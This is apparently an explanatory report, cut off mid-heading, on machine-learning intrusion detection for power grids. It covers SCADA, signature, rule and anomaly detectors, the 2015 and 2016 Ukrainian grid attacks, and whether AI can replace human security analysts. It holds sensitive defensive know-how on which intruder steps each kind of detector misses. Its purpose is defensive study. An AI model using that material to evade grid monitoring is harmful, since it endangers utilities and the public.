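# AI intrusion detection in power grids: whether it can replace human operators, and how it can be attacked

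## How a power grid is watched, and the argument for handing the watch to AI

Intrusion detection in a power grid means watching the computers, networks and meters that run the grid for signs of an attacker. Electricity companies use software to compare activity on these systems with stored patterns of known attacks or with hand-written rules, and staff examine whatever the software flags. Researchers and vendors are now adding machine learning, in which a program learns from past data what normal operation or an attack looks like. Some of them argue that such programs should take over most of the watching and much of what people do after an alarm.

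A power grid relies on operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment rather than handle office tasks such as mail and invoices. OT systems once ran in isolation, on their own protocols. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how companies then connected them to business networks and gave them standard computers and operating systems. These changes made remote work and data sharing easier but removed much of the isolation that had kept outsiders away.

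### One measurement and one command

Grid companies run their substations remotely through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), a system that brings readings from scattered sites to a control room and carries commands back. For example, a sensor that measures the current in a transmission line leaving a substation passes its reading to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a field computer that gathers data from nearby equipment and relays commands to it. The SCADA server at the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), and the RTU replies by fibre, telephone line, radio or satellite. The server logs the reading, checks it against the range that engineers have set as acceptable, and displays it beside the line on a diagram on the operator's screen. Other software in the control centre combines the many imperfect readings into one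 consistent picture of the grid, a calculation called state estimation.

A command travels the same path in reverse. The operator sees the line nearing its limit and decides to open a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects it. They select the breaker on the screen and confirm. The server sends a message to the RTU, which triggers the mechanism that separates the breaker's contacts. At the next poll, the RTU reports the breaker as open and the symbol on the screen changes.

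Operators in the control room don't see a breaker directly and know its state only through messages, so an attacker who can forge or alter messages can open a breaker that nobody ordered open, or make an open one appear closed. NIST lists both as possible incidents, describing them as unauthorised commands that shut down equipment and false information that hides a change or leads operators to take a wrong action.

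Power grids have long relied on automation, partly because people cannot react as fast as some processes require. For example, a protective relay is a substation device that trips a breaker when it measures a fault, using its own local programming without instructions from the control room. But this task differs from judging whether a valid-looking command came from a colleague or an intruder. A relay applies fixed logic to physical quantities such as current, and engineers can test that logic before they install it.

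### Why a substation is not an office

OT components last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, by NIST's estimate, compared with three to five for office computers. Many older ones lack encryption, error logs or password protection. They often have too little memory for added security software, and some vendors withdraw support from customers who install it without approval. Utilities must test updates thoroughly before applying them, and may need days or weeks to plan the outage. A utility that cannot fix or harden a device can still watch its traffic, which is one reason detection matters so much in power grids.

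The traffic is also unusually regular. A SCADA server polls the same devices at the same intervals day and night, and an RTU generates no web or email traffic. Odd behaviour is common on an office network and mostly means nothing, but on a control network a new connection or an unfamiliar type of message stands out. This regularity is much of the appeal of software that learns what normal traffic looks like.

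A wrong response can also do more harm in a power grid than in an office. If security software cuts off a suspicious laptop, it at worst inconveniences an employee. If it cuts off an RTU, the control room can no longer monitor or command a substation. NIST describes a scenario in which a failed microwave link to a transmission SCADA system takes away monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, and the imbalance sets off cascading failures across the grid. Under NIST's guide, any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Even a reboot, the standard remedy in an office, may be unacceptable.

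### Three kinds of detection, and how to score them

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors network traffic, devices or measurements and raises an alert when it finds signs of a possible attack. It can work in three ways, and many products combine them.

A *signature* is a stored pattern of a known attack, such as a string of bytes from a piece of malware. A *specification rule* is a hand-written statement of permitted behaviour, for example that only the SCADA server may send switching commands to a certain RTU. It needs no earlier example of an attack, but someone has to keep it up to date. An *anomaly detector* flags departures from a model of normal behaviour, which it now usually learns from recorded data. Other learned detectors also train on labelled examples of attacks.

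An intruder with an engineer's stolen password could log in to the SCADA server and open a breaker at three in the morning. Signature detection would miss this because the attack uses no malware. A rule that allows commands only from the SCADA server would miss it too, because the command comes from that server. An anomaly detector may raise an alert because the engineer has never switched anything at that hour, but it may also raise a false alarm when the real engineer comes in then to deal with a storm.

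The attacks each of these methods can find depend on the data it reads. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of data. Network headers show which devices communicate, how often and with what type of message. Payloads, the contents of the messages, carry the reported values and the commands. Physical measurements show the state of the grid and are related to one another by the laws of power flow. On real traffic in a common grid-control protocol, the paper's network-based detection caught between 87% and 98% of attacks that disturbed the structure of the communication, but only between 11% and 35% of attacks that falsified values inside otherwise ordinary messages. A better model reading the same headers would not close that gap, because the headers do not contain the falsified values.

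Those percentages are *recall*, the share of attacks that a detector flags. Recall alone is easy to maximise, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect score. The other half of the account is the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a utility cuts a recording of its network traffic into 10,000 short windows, of which 100 contain part of an attack, and runs a detector over them:

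| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack windows | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless windows | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90/100, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is 198/9,900, or 0.02. Both look good, yet only 90 of the 288 alerts are correct, a share of 0.31, because harmless windows are so much more common than attacks. The *F1 score* combines recall with this share of correct alerts in a single number from 0 to 1:

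$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.31 \times 0.90}{0.31 + 0.90} \approx 0.46$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two. Researchers who test several attack types often report *macro-F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each type. A detector that scores 0.9 on a common attack and 0.3 on a rare one has a macro-F1 of 0.6.

### The people, and the four jobs

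"Human operator" can mean either of two people in this debate. The control-room operator runs the grid in real time, watching flows and voltages and switching equipment. The security analyst examines alerts and decides whether they show an intrusion, usually from a security operations centre (SOC) that may also cover the company's office network. The two are trained differently, so an analyst may never have switched a breaker and an operator may not recognise a stolen login. NIST recommends including both on the team responsible for operational technology (OT) security, along with a control engineer, IT staff, management and physical security staff. Most proposals to replace people are about the analyst, but the analyst's work often raises questions that only the control room can answer.

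Responding to the breaker that opened at three in the morning takes four steps. A person or a system must first *notice* that the event is unusual. The next step is *diagnosing* the cause: a relay may have tripped the breaker because of a fault, a colleague may have switched it without logging the work, an RTU may be failing, or an intruder may be inside. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) treats telling physical incidents from malicious actions as something operators must be able to do, and presents a classifier to help. *Deciding* means choosing among responses that all have drawbacks. For example, cutting the substation's data link would shut the intruder out but also stop the control room from monitoring the substation. *Acting* means carrying out the chosen response, such as blocking an account, closing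 a connection or sending a crew to work the breaker by hand.

Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, describes a typical division of these jobs. Its software learns a baseline for a substation, switches automatically from learning to protection, and flags an intruder on the control centre's network. It then notifies operators and SOC staff, who carry out the response plan, so people still do the three jobs other than noticing the intruder.

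### The argument in five premises

The case for handing over the whole watch needs five claims:

1. Signatures and fixed rules miss too many attacks.
2. Learned detectors catch those attacks at a bearable error rate.
3. They still do so when they are themselves the target.
4. Software can also do the rest of the human work: diagnosing, deciding and acting.
5. The grid is no worse off when the automation fails.

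Premises 1 and 2 are enough to justify buying a learned detector, but not removing anyone, since the detector's alerts could go to the same analysts as before. The step from better detection to fewer people depends on premise 4. Premises 3 and 5 cover cases where an attacker has studied the detector or the software has stopped working, and a grid company has to plan for those cases in particular.

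The premises also depend on one another, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an error. When analysts review the detector's alerts, the 198 false alarms in the table take some hours to check. If software isolated a substation after each one, the same detector with the same score would have cut off the control room's view of a substation 198 times for no reason. So evidence for premise 2 from a setting with human reviewers does not carry over to the setting that premise 4 describes.

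Vendors argue mostly for premises 1, 2 and 4. Darktrace advertises AI that detects in power grids "what rules-based tools miss". D3 Security's *AI-Autonomous SOC for U.S. Electric Utilities* makes the same argument, citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that US agencies found in American infrastructure networks. Its members use stolen credentials and administrative tools already on a network, so signature-based detection has little to match. The company supports premise 2 with figures from its customers: 144,000 alerts a day reduced to 20,000, and 99% accuracy in sorting them. These are a seller's figures, and the sources of the alerts matter as much as the numbers. D3 Security discloses that its product does not take in OT events when first installed, and that connecting them takes 4 to 12 weeks of configuration.

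Doubts about premises 3 and 5 come largely from researchers and public bodies. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz, who runs a laboratory on the security of physical systems, calls AI "both a shield and a target for the grid". His laboratory has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. Zonouz does not expect anyone to build an AI that never fails, and wants a grid that keeps running safely when its AI fails. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that New York's regulators found that utilities' increasing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

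### Who wants what

Much of the research aims only at detection. Developers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a system that classifies infrastructure communications as malicious or benign, separates man-made events from natural ones, and alerts operators. Sandia National Laboratories has a neural network that also alerts human operators and runs on inexpensive single-board computers, and Sandia Lab News shows its staff working to integrate one at a utility. *Sandia researchers use AI to detect cyber attacks on grid* (Rogerson, 2025) quotes the project's leader, Shamina Hossain-McKenzie, who says the benefit is that operators can detect problems faster and so mitigate them faster.

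Others want AI to reduce the number of security staff, or at least keep it from growing. Subo Guha, an executive at the security vendor Stellar Cyber, writes in Power Magazine's *The Five Layers of AI Safeguarding the Utility Industry* that AI agents let "lean security teams" prioritise threats and sort alerts "with minimal human supervision". D3 Security promises coverage that grows "with AI maturity, not headcount", and says 20% of electric utilities feel confident that they have enough cybersecurity talent. A staff shortage is a real reason to automate work that a utility cannot hire analysts to do, but it does not show that the utility can do without the analysts it already has.

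*Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* (2025) makes the boldest published case for handing the watch to AI. It calls for a move from "human-centric to AI-first" security operations and predicts "inevitable compromise" for organisations that keep to manual ones, because it says attackers equipped with AI work at 20 times human speed. If that is right, human judgement comes too late, even if it is better than software's. The evidence is a contest in operational technology (OT) security, run by the company Dragos, in which teams solve puzzles for points. The paper reports that its agent, CAI, ranked first and solved 94% of the challenges. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), which covers the same contest, more modestly calls CAI a "Top-10 Ranker" in its title and ties its 37% speed advantage over the average of the top five to the early phase.

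Fast attackers already exist. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that OpenAI met electricity executives in the summer of 2026 to discuss securing the grid, amid revelations about its own products' role in a large cyberattack, and offered AI to strengthen the companies' defences. But a capture-the-flag score only shows how quickly an agent solves set problems. The contest has no months of uneventful traffic, no false alarms to count and no substation that loses power after a wrong move. *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag* concludes that in 2030 security operations without AI agents will look as outdated as networks without firewalls. Even if that is right, utilities can still employ analysts. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* proposes a joint human and AI centre where agents do the first sorting of alerts, network forensics and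 the initial response.

Hardly anyone defends fully replacing human operators. The literature around CAI grades automation from Level 0, where people do everything by hand, to Level 5, where AI handles all security tasks in all conditions. *Cybersecurity AI: The Dangerous Gap Between Automation and Autonomy* (2025) calls Level 5 an aspirational goal and says CAI aims for Level 4, where a human supervises the agent's choices. *CAI Fluency* (2025) describes Level 5 as theoretical and a source of "significant concerns about accountability and control". The five-premise argument is therefore a composite. Each premise except perhaps the last has advocates, but almost nobody endorses the full conclusion.

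Opposition is easier to find. Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accept AI for detecting anomalies and threats but advise operators to limit its active control of operational technology without a human in the loop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) adds that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. One reason is that such models sometimes fabricate plausible answers, an objection that better models could weaken. Another is that humans are responsible for safety, which greater accuracy would not change. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) also holds humans responsible, but allows software to act within limits, from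 a catalogue of actions that people have defined beforehand. Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at Dominion Energy writing in a personal capacity about utility AI in general, expects a grid in which algorithms "augment rather than replace" human decisions.

D3 Security sells an "AI-autonomous" security operations center, but a human analyst must approve every fix it proposes, because a wrong automated action could trip protective relays or disrupt generation. D3 also reports a 95% rate of "autonomous case closure", meaning that the system closes those cases as non-attacks without a human decision. If one of them was an intrusion, no fix is proposed and the analyst's approval is never sought.

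## What signatures and fixed rules catch and what they miss

The first premise of the argument for AI is that signatures and fixed rules miss too many attacks. These two methods fail in different cases. A signature describes an attack that someone has already seen, while a specification rule describes what the grid's equipment is allowed to do.

### How a signature match works

Suppose analysts find that a malicious program always contains a certain sequence of four bytes. They add this signature to a detector, which then raises an alert whenever a file or message contains it. In random data, a given four-byte sequence turns up about once in 4.3 billion positions (256⁴), and real signatures are usually longer, so false alarms are rare. The alert also identifies the program, which saves the analyst much of the diagnosis. But if the attacker rewrites the program and changes one of those bytes,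 the signature no longer matches.

Signatures miss new malware because nobody has yet extracted a pattern from it. One example is the malware used to attack Kyiv's grid, where a substation lost power on 17 December 2016. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, the security company learned of the malware only on 8 June 2017, when the Slovak antivirus firm ESET notified it. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, then wrote a signature from the samples, as its *CRASHOVERRIDE Malware* records. The signature came almost six months after the attack and could protect later victims only if the attackers reused their code.

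Faster analysis would not help against stolen passwords or malicious commands. A message that opens a breaker looks the same whether an operator or an intruder sends it, so a signature for that message would raise an alert every time the control room opened a breaker.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for one to six hours. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage. The most detailed account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute.

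The intruders had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier by emailing staff Word and Excel files that installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware if the recipient agreed to run macros. A signature was most likely to catch the attack at this stage, because attackers had already used BlackEnergy 3 against industrial sites in 2014. A rule about control traffic would have missed the infection because it was in the office network, but an employee could have refused to run the macros and reported the email.

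Even a perfect BlackEnergy signature might only have made the intruders switch to another tool. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, points out that any remote access program would have worked, and that the attack reportedly used none of BlackEnergy's special capabilities.

The intruders next stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections staff use for remote work. The VPNs apparently required only a password, and a signature had nothing to match because the logins used valid ones. A fixed rule could have flagged connections outside agreed hours. E-ISAC and SANS recommend limiting the hours of remote access and monitoring how long and how often people connect. They also advise security staff to ask control-room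 operators about anything odd, because intruders who are learning a system may send test commands that an operator would notice but not think to report.

On the afternoon of the attack, the intruders took over operators' workstations, locked the operators out, and opened breakers through the ordinary control screens. At least 27 substations went offline. Signatures could not catch this because the intruders were using the companies' own software. E-ISAC and SANS conclude that application whitelisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs, would not have stopped the breaker operations either. In at least one case, the intruders sent commands from their own remote computer, which a rule listing permitted senders could have flagged. That rule would have missed commands from the operators' workstations. Catching those would require a rule about behaviour, such as an alert when one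 account opens breakers at many substations within minutes. By then the operators already knew about the attack, but they could not respond from their screens.

At the same time, the intruders overwrote the built-in software of devices that relay commands to substations, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely. E-ISAC and SANS say that such an upload causes a spike in traffic that defenders can spot even without a record of normal activity. An alert then would have come too late to prevent the outage, but it might have helped the companies understand why their commands no longer worked.

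Press reports suggest that none of the three companies continuously monitored its control network, so there was probably no rule-based detector in place. The outage is therefore good evidence that antivirus software was not enough, but little evidence of how a rule-based detector would have performed.

### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, a transmission substation near Kyiv lost power at 23:53 on 17 December. ESET, which named the malware Industroyer, says the outage lasted an hour. In 2015 attackers had opened the breakers by hand through the control screens, but Industroyer could send the commands itself. Its modules produced valid messages in four grid-control protocols, including IEC 60870-5-104, which European control rooms use to communicate with distant substations, and IEC 61850, which equipment inside substations uses.

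The evidence that Industroyer caused the outage built up gradually. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated the public evidence for the link only "possibly true", because the grid company had not confirmed finding the malware. Slowik's *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) later reconstructed the intrusion from system logs and forensic data. The table adds to that timeline what each kind of monitoring could plausibly have detected.

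| 2016 | What the intruders did | Signature | Fixed rule | Attentive person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By October | Entered the office network, possibly through a phishing email | Only if they used known malware | Nothing on the control network yet | The recipient of the email |
| 1 December | Created two privileged accounts on a server linked to the control network, then switched off its event log | Nothing | New privileged account; logging switched off | An administrator who had not created the accounts |
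| 12 December | Tried the same administrator login on over 100 machines | Nothing in the logins themselves | One account contacting many machines in quick succession | An analyst reading the login records |
| 16–17 December | Copied Industroyer to machines that could reach grid equipment | Nothing, as the malware was new | New programs on machines that rarely change | A technician checking those machines |
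| 17 December, 23:53 | Opened the breakers | Nothing | Commands from a machine not permitted to send them | The control-room operators, at once |

Slowik finds that conventional antivirus could have caught only two parts of the attack: a publicly available password-stealing tool that the intruders had barely disguised, and a backdoor that they may not have needed. Almost everything else they did before the final stage used real passwords and the administrative tools already on the machines.

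The fixed-rule column has many more entries, and none of them requires machine learning. A utility could write the rule "alert when someone switches off logging on this server" in one line. But it would first have to collect the records, and Slowik says industrial networks typically lack the visibility to do so. The intruders' first step on the server also shows why a company should send copies of its logs to another machine.

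One of Industroyer's modules could search for equipment by trying to contact every address on its part of the network, which Slowik calls "exceptionally noisy". A list of permitted connections would have produced an alert for nearly every attempt. But it might have missed the final commands, because the module for IEC 60870-5-104 could replace the legitimate communication program on an infected machine. If that machine normally commanded the substation, the orders to open breakers would have come from a permitted address.

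The intruders also tried to disable the substation's protective relays, but failed because a programming error sent their messages to the wrong addresses. Dragos interprets the blackout as a first step towards this more dangerous attack. An address list could have flagged the misdirected messages too, although a utility cannot count on attackers making mistakes.

The people in the control room limited the damage. They switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik.

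### A substation that talks to two addresses

Rules can catch new attacks because grid equipment does only a few things. *Methods for Actors in the Electric Power System* (2020) notes that power systems have comparatively few types of device, which stay in service for a long time. It proposes three layers of checks: who may communicate, which protocols they may use, and whether the messages fit a model of correct behaviour.

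Consider a substation whose RTU exchanges messages with only two addresses, the main control server and a backup. The main server may request readings and send commands. The backup may only request readings. An engineer can write this as a short list:

| Sender | May request readings | May send commands |
|---|---|---|
| Main server | Yes | Yes |
| Backup server | Yes | No |
| Any other address | No | No |

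If the local network has room for 254 addresses and the RTU uses one, 251 of the others should never contact it. A message from any of them raises an alert, whether it comes from known malware, new malware or a contractor's misconfigured laptop. A command from the backup server also raises an alert, although its address is familiar. The detector needs no training period.

If a technician connects a laptop to the RTU for scheduled maintenance, the rule fires. The analyst sees which line of the list the laptop broke, checks the work schedule and closes the alert. The company can prevent this alert by permitting the laptop's address for the duration of the visit. But if an intruder takes over the main server, every command they send from it satisfies the list and raises no alert.

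### What the tests measured

Sen, van der Velde and colleagues (2022), in *On Specification-based Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested a fuller version of this idea on IEC 60870-5-104 traffic. They used an entirely physical test grid with a substation, a battery, solar installations and a control room. Their software generates rules from a description of the grid. Besides addresses, it checks whether each data point belongs to the device that reports it, whether a device is allowed to send that type of message (a sensor may send measurements but not commands), and whether a value lies within the equipment's technical limits.

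The software also tracks the order of messages with a finite automaton, a model with a fixed set of states and only certain allowed moves between them. A connection begins in a stopped state, and only a start message and its confirmation can move it to the state that allows commands and readings. A command that arrives before the start message breaks the protocol and triggers an alert, even if its sender and contents are valid.

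| Test | Events | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 200 | 0 |
| Unknown device contacts an RTU | 115 | 115 |
| False readings with a data-point address that belongs to another device | 10 | 10 |
| False readings with correct addresses and plausible values | 10 | 0 |

Recall across all the attack packets is 125/135, or 0.93, but that number mostly reflects how many packets the unknown device happened to send. Averaged over the three types of attack, recall is 0.67. The software caught every packet that broke a rule and none that obeyed all the rules, which is more informative than either figure. It raised no false alarms in normal operation, but when a test finds none in 200 independent events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). On the 9,900 harmless windows of the earlier example, that would mean up to about 150 false alarms.

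Sen and colleagues defend the approach even though it missed ten packets. They argue that an attacker who must keep every value within the technical limits can do less harm and must first learn a great deal about the grid, which creates more chances of detection. This is persuasive for falsified readings and for settings such as a solar installation's output. It doesn't help much with breakers, because "open" is always a permitted value. The 2015 intruders blacked out at least 27 substations with commands that a list of permitted values would have accepted from an operator's workstation.

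Comparable numbers for other grid protocols are scarce. Sen and colleagues compare their system with earlier ones using only ratings, because the tests differed too much to compare results directly. They rate detection quality as low for a specification-based system for IEC 61850, medium for a system that analyses the meaning of commands in DNP3 (the protocol typical of North American grids), and high for their own. Because the developers were rating their own system against competitors, these ratings can't be used to rank the protocols.

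Simple limits on physical values do much worse than rules about addresses. *Data4Cyber* (2026) tested basic detectors on data from a distribution grid with solar panels and batteries. Minimum and maximum limits derived from attack-free data caught 59% of attack records but flagged 47% of harmless ones. A check based on existence caught 99.9% but flagged 63% of harmless records. The subtler attacks changed the behaviour of only one solar installation or battery, and their effects could overlap with ordinary variation in output. Isolation Forest, a machine-learning method that detects unusual combinations of values, flagged only 10% of harmless records but caught just 37% of attacks.

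The data a detector monitors can matter as much as whether it uses rules or machine learning. *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) ran four detectors, two monitoring communication and two monitoring the physical process, on the same labelled attacks on an industrial system. Only the communication detectors gave reliable alerts for some attack techniques, and only the process detectors responded to another.

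### What it costs to keep rules current

Fixed rules require staff to list what the grid is allowed to do and to update that list whenever the grid changes. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes considerable manual effort and knowledge from several fields. If a company has 300 substations and each changes twice a year, through a new device, a replaced RTU or a different backup server, its staff must make 600 correct updates a year. Forgetting to add a device causes false alarms, which draw attention to the error. It is worse to forget to remove one, because its old address stays on the permitted list and nothing reveals the error before an intruder adopts that address.

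Generating the rules automatically reduces the work. Companies that use IEC 61850 already describe their substations in the standard's configuration language, and software can derive the permitted communication from those files. IEC 60870-5-104 has no such description, so Sen and colleagues had to build a model of the grid first. Staff then maintain one model rather than thousands of rules, but an error in the model affects every rule that depends on it. A finished rule set is also hard to reuse elsewhere because two industrial systems are rarely identical, as Wolsing (2026) observes in a dissertation on industrial intrusion detection.

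Timing rules are particularly fragile. Sen and colleagues set a maximum round-trip time for messages to a device, and got false alarms whenever they made the limit too tight. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, used a simulation to measure how this problem worsens when a plant replaces cables with radio. Messages on one link arrived every 100 milliseconds on average with either, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the intervals vary, was 0.02 milliseconds by cable and 0.67 by radio with interference. An alert set at three standard deviations for the cable would allow intervals to differ from the average by 0.06 milliseconds. If the radio intervals followed a normal distribution, about 93% of harmless ones would exceed that limit.

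Lenz and colleagues also cite research suggesting that industrial traffic is generally less regular than engineers often assume. They tried to avoid hand-set parameters by giving data from a water-treatment plant to a large language model. Monitoring the whole plant needed more memory than their computing node had. When the model monitored individual parts of the process, it raised alerts almost constantly, except in one part where the readings varied little. The researchers could not tell why it raised them. The experiment tested only one type of model, and others might work better, but using AI instead of expert settings saved no effort here.

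### How much of the first premise holds

Signatures alone are not enough. In both Ukrainian attacks, the steps that led directly to the blackout contained nothing a signature could match, and the intruders could have replaced the known malware or done without it. Signatures are still worth having because they are inexpensive and precise, and because attackers reuse tools.

Fixed rules miss an intruder who sends permitted commands from a permitted machine, and they miss false readings that stay within plausible limits. Machine learning is one way to narrow that gap, but there are others. Requiring a second proof of identity on the VPN would have made stolen passwords far less useful in 2015. E-ISAC and SANS also suggest restricting each workstation to part of the grid, so that someone who takes over one cannot black out the whole region. A few rules about logins and accounts could have exposed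 the Kyiv intruders on 1 December, 16 days before the blackout.

Learned detectors could still flag departures from normal that nobody thought to write a rule for. Their reported scores are often above 99%, but *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) points out that researchers typically train such detectors on the same types of attack they test them on. So a signature missing an unknown attack is no evidence that a learned detector would have caught it.

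## How machine-learning detectors work on grid data

The second premise of the argument for AI is that learned detectors catch attacks that signatures and rules miss, with a tolerable error rate. A learned detector is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a program sets by working through recorded data, so nobody has to describe an attack in advance. But people still decide what to record, how to summarise it and how unusual an event must be to raise an alert. A poor choice at any of these steps can make even a good formula perform badly.

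### From raw data to an alert

Hoque and colleagues built a detector following the usual steps. They started with public recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements, made during normal operation and five kinds of attack, including ransomware and false data injection. The recordings contain millions of packets and readings. The researchers cut them into half-second windows and kept only those with both network and electrical data, which left 1,529 windows, 352 of them harmless.

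They then reduced each window to 34 numbers, called features. Twenty-two are the means and standard deviations of 11 electrical quantities, such as the frequency, the current in each phase and the breaker's status. The other 12 describe the traffic, including the number of packets, their sizes, the number of devices that sent them and the share that used each protocol. A window might become "40 packets, 3 senders, mean current 410 amperes" and so on. This summary discards the order of the packets and the contents of the messages.

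Training sets the formula's numbers so that attack windows get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The detector raises an alert when a score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that 95 of 100 attack windows and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones score above 0.5, while 80 attack windows and 5 harmless ones score above 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 45 false alarms but misses 15 more attack windows. One common method, the Youden index, picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Of these two thresholds, it picks 0.5, because 0.95 − 0.05 is larger than 0.80 − 0.005. The method weights a percentage point of either rate equally, although harmless windows far outnumber attack windows on a real network.

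### Learning from labelled attacks

A supervised detector trains on windows that someone has labelled as harmless or as an attack. A *random forest* does this with many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The program looks for questions that separate the two groups, often by a measure called Gini impurity:

$$G = 1 - p_{\text{attack}}^2 - p_{\text{harmless}}^2$$

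Here the two *p*s are the shares of attack and harmless windows in a group. A group of two attacks and eight harmless windows has an impurity of 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. If the question "more than three senders?" separates both attacks from all eight harmless windows, the impurity on each side is 0. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data, and each of its questions can use only a few randomly selected features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the forest takes a majority vote.

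*Gradient boosting* also uses trees but builds them one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A *neural network* passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Some networks suit particular kinds of data. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns among neighbouring inputs, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries information from one time step to the next.

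All of these detectors need examples of attacks, but few utilities have many from their own networks. So researchers stage attacks in test grids or simulate them, and train the detector to recognise those.

### Learning only what is normal

An unsupervised detector trains without labels, usually on data from normal operation alone. A simple version counts how often each type of message occurs. Hoque and colleagues score a window of traffic by the average surprise of its messages. A message type that makes up a share *p* of normal traffic has a surprise of −ln *p*, so the surprise is 0.7 for a routine report that makes up half the traffic and 6.9 for a command that makes up one message in a thousand.

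An *isolation forest* splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate one window from all the others. Unusual windows need fewer splits. A window's score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is its average number of splits and *c* is the average expected for the sample size. For a sample of 256 windows, *c* is about 10.2, so a window that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.50 and one that needs only 4 scores 0.76.

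An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It does this well only for data that resemble its training data. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the *n* inputs *x* and their rebuilt values *x̂*:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Suppose an autoencoder reads the current at each end of a power line, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the state of the line's breaker (1 for closed, 0 for open):

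| | Current, end A | Current, end B | Breaker | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.00 | |
| Rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| Readings with a false breaker state | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.00 | |
| Rebuilt | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the false breaker state raises an alert. A line with an open breaker normally carries no current, but limits on single values would not catch the false state because each value is permitted on its own. An engineer could write a rule for this case, but the autoencoder can learn such relationships among hundreds of readings without anyone listing them.

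*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (Moore, 2026) compares supervised and unsupervised detectors on simulated substation traffic. GOOSE is the part of the IEC 61850 standard that lets protective devices exchange trip signals within milliseconds. About 93% of the messages were harmless, and the rest came from seven kinds of attack. The supervised random forest was trained on labelled examples of both harmless and attack messages, while the unsupervised autoencoders were trained only on harmless ones. The false-alarm figures in the table are derived from the paper's published scores.

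| Detector | Recall | F1 | False alarms per 10,000 decisions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.95 | 40 | 21.8 ms |
| Autoencoder reading several messages in a row | 0.85 | 0.87 | 70 | 1.1 ms |
| Autoencoder reading one message at a time | 0.84 | 0.58 | 710 | 0.04 ms |

Reading several messages in a row helps because GOOSE messages carry two counters, one that rises with every change of state and one that rises with every repeat. An old message that an attacker resends looks normal by itself, but its counters do not follow from the messages before it. Moore chose the detection threshold by the Youden index, which may also explain some of the simpler autoencoder's false alarms. Choosing it this way required labelled attacks, so even these unsupervised detectors depended on labelled data.

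Moore recommends the autoencoders that read sequences because protective devices need their messages within 4 milliseconds and the random forest takes 22. But that limit matters only for a detector that sits in the path of the messages. A detector that watches a copy of the traffic doesn't delay them, and Moore notes that the software library probably inflates the forest's time. All the detectors did far worse on a second testbed, which is one of several reasons such scores may not hold in real use.

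According to Moore, the detector in *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) caught over 99% of attacks on real traffic with a false-positive rate below 5%, and identified the protocol field that triggered each alarm. Knowing the field gives the analyst a place to start.

### Forecasting what a power plant should report

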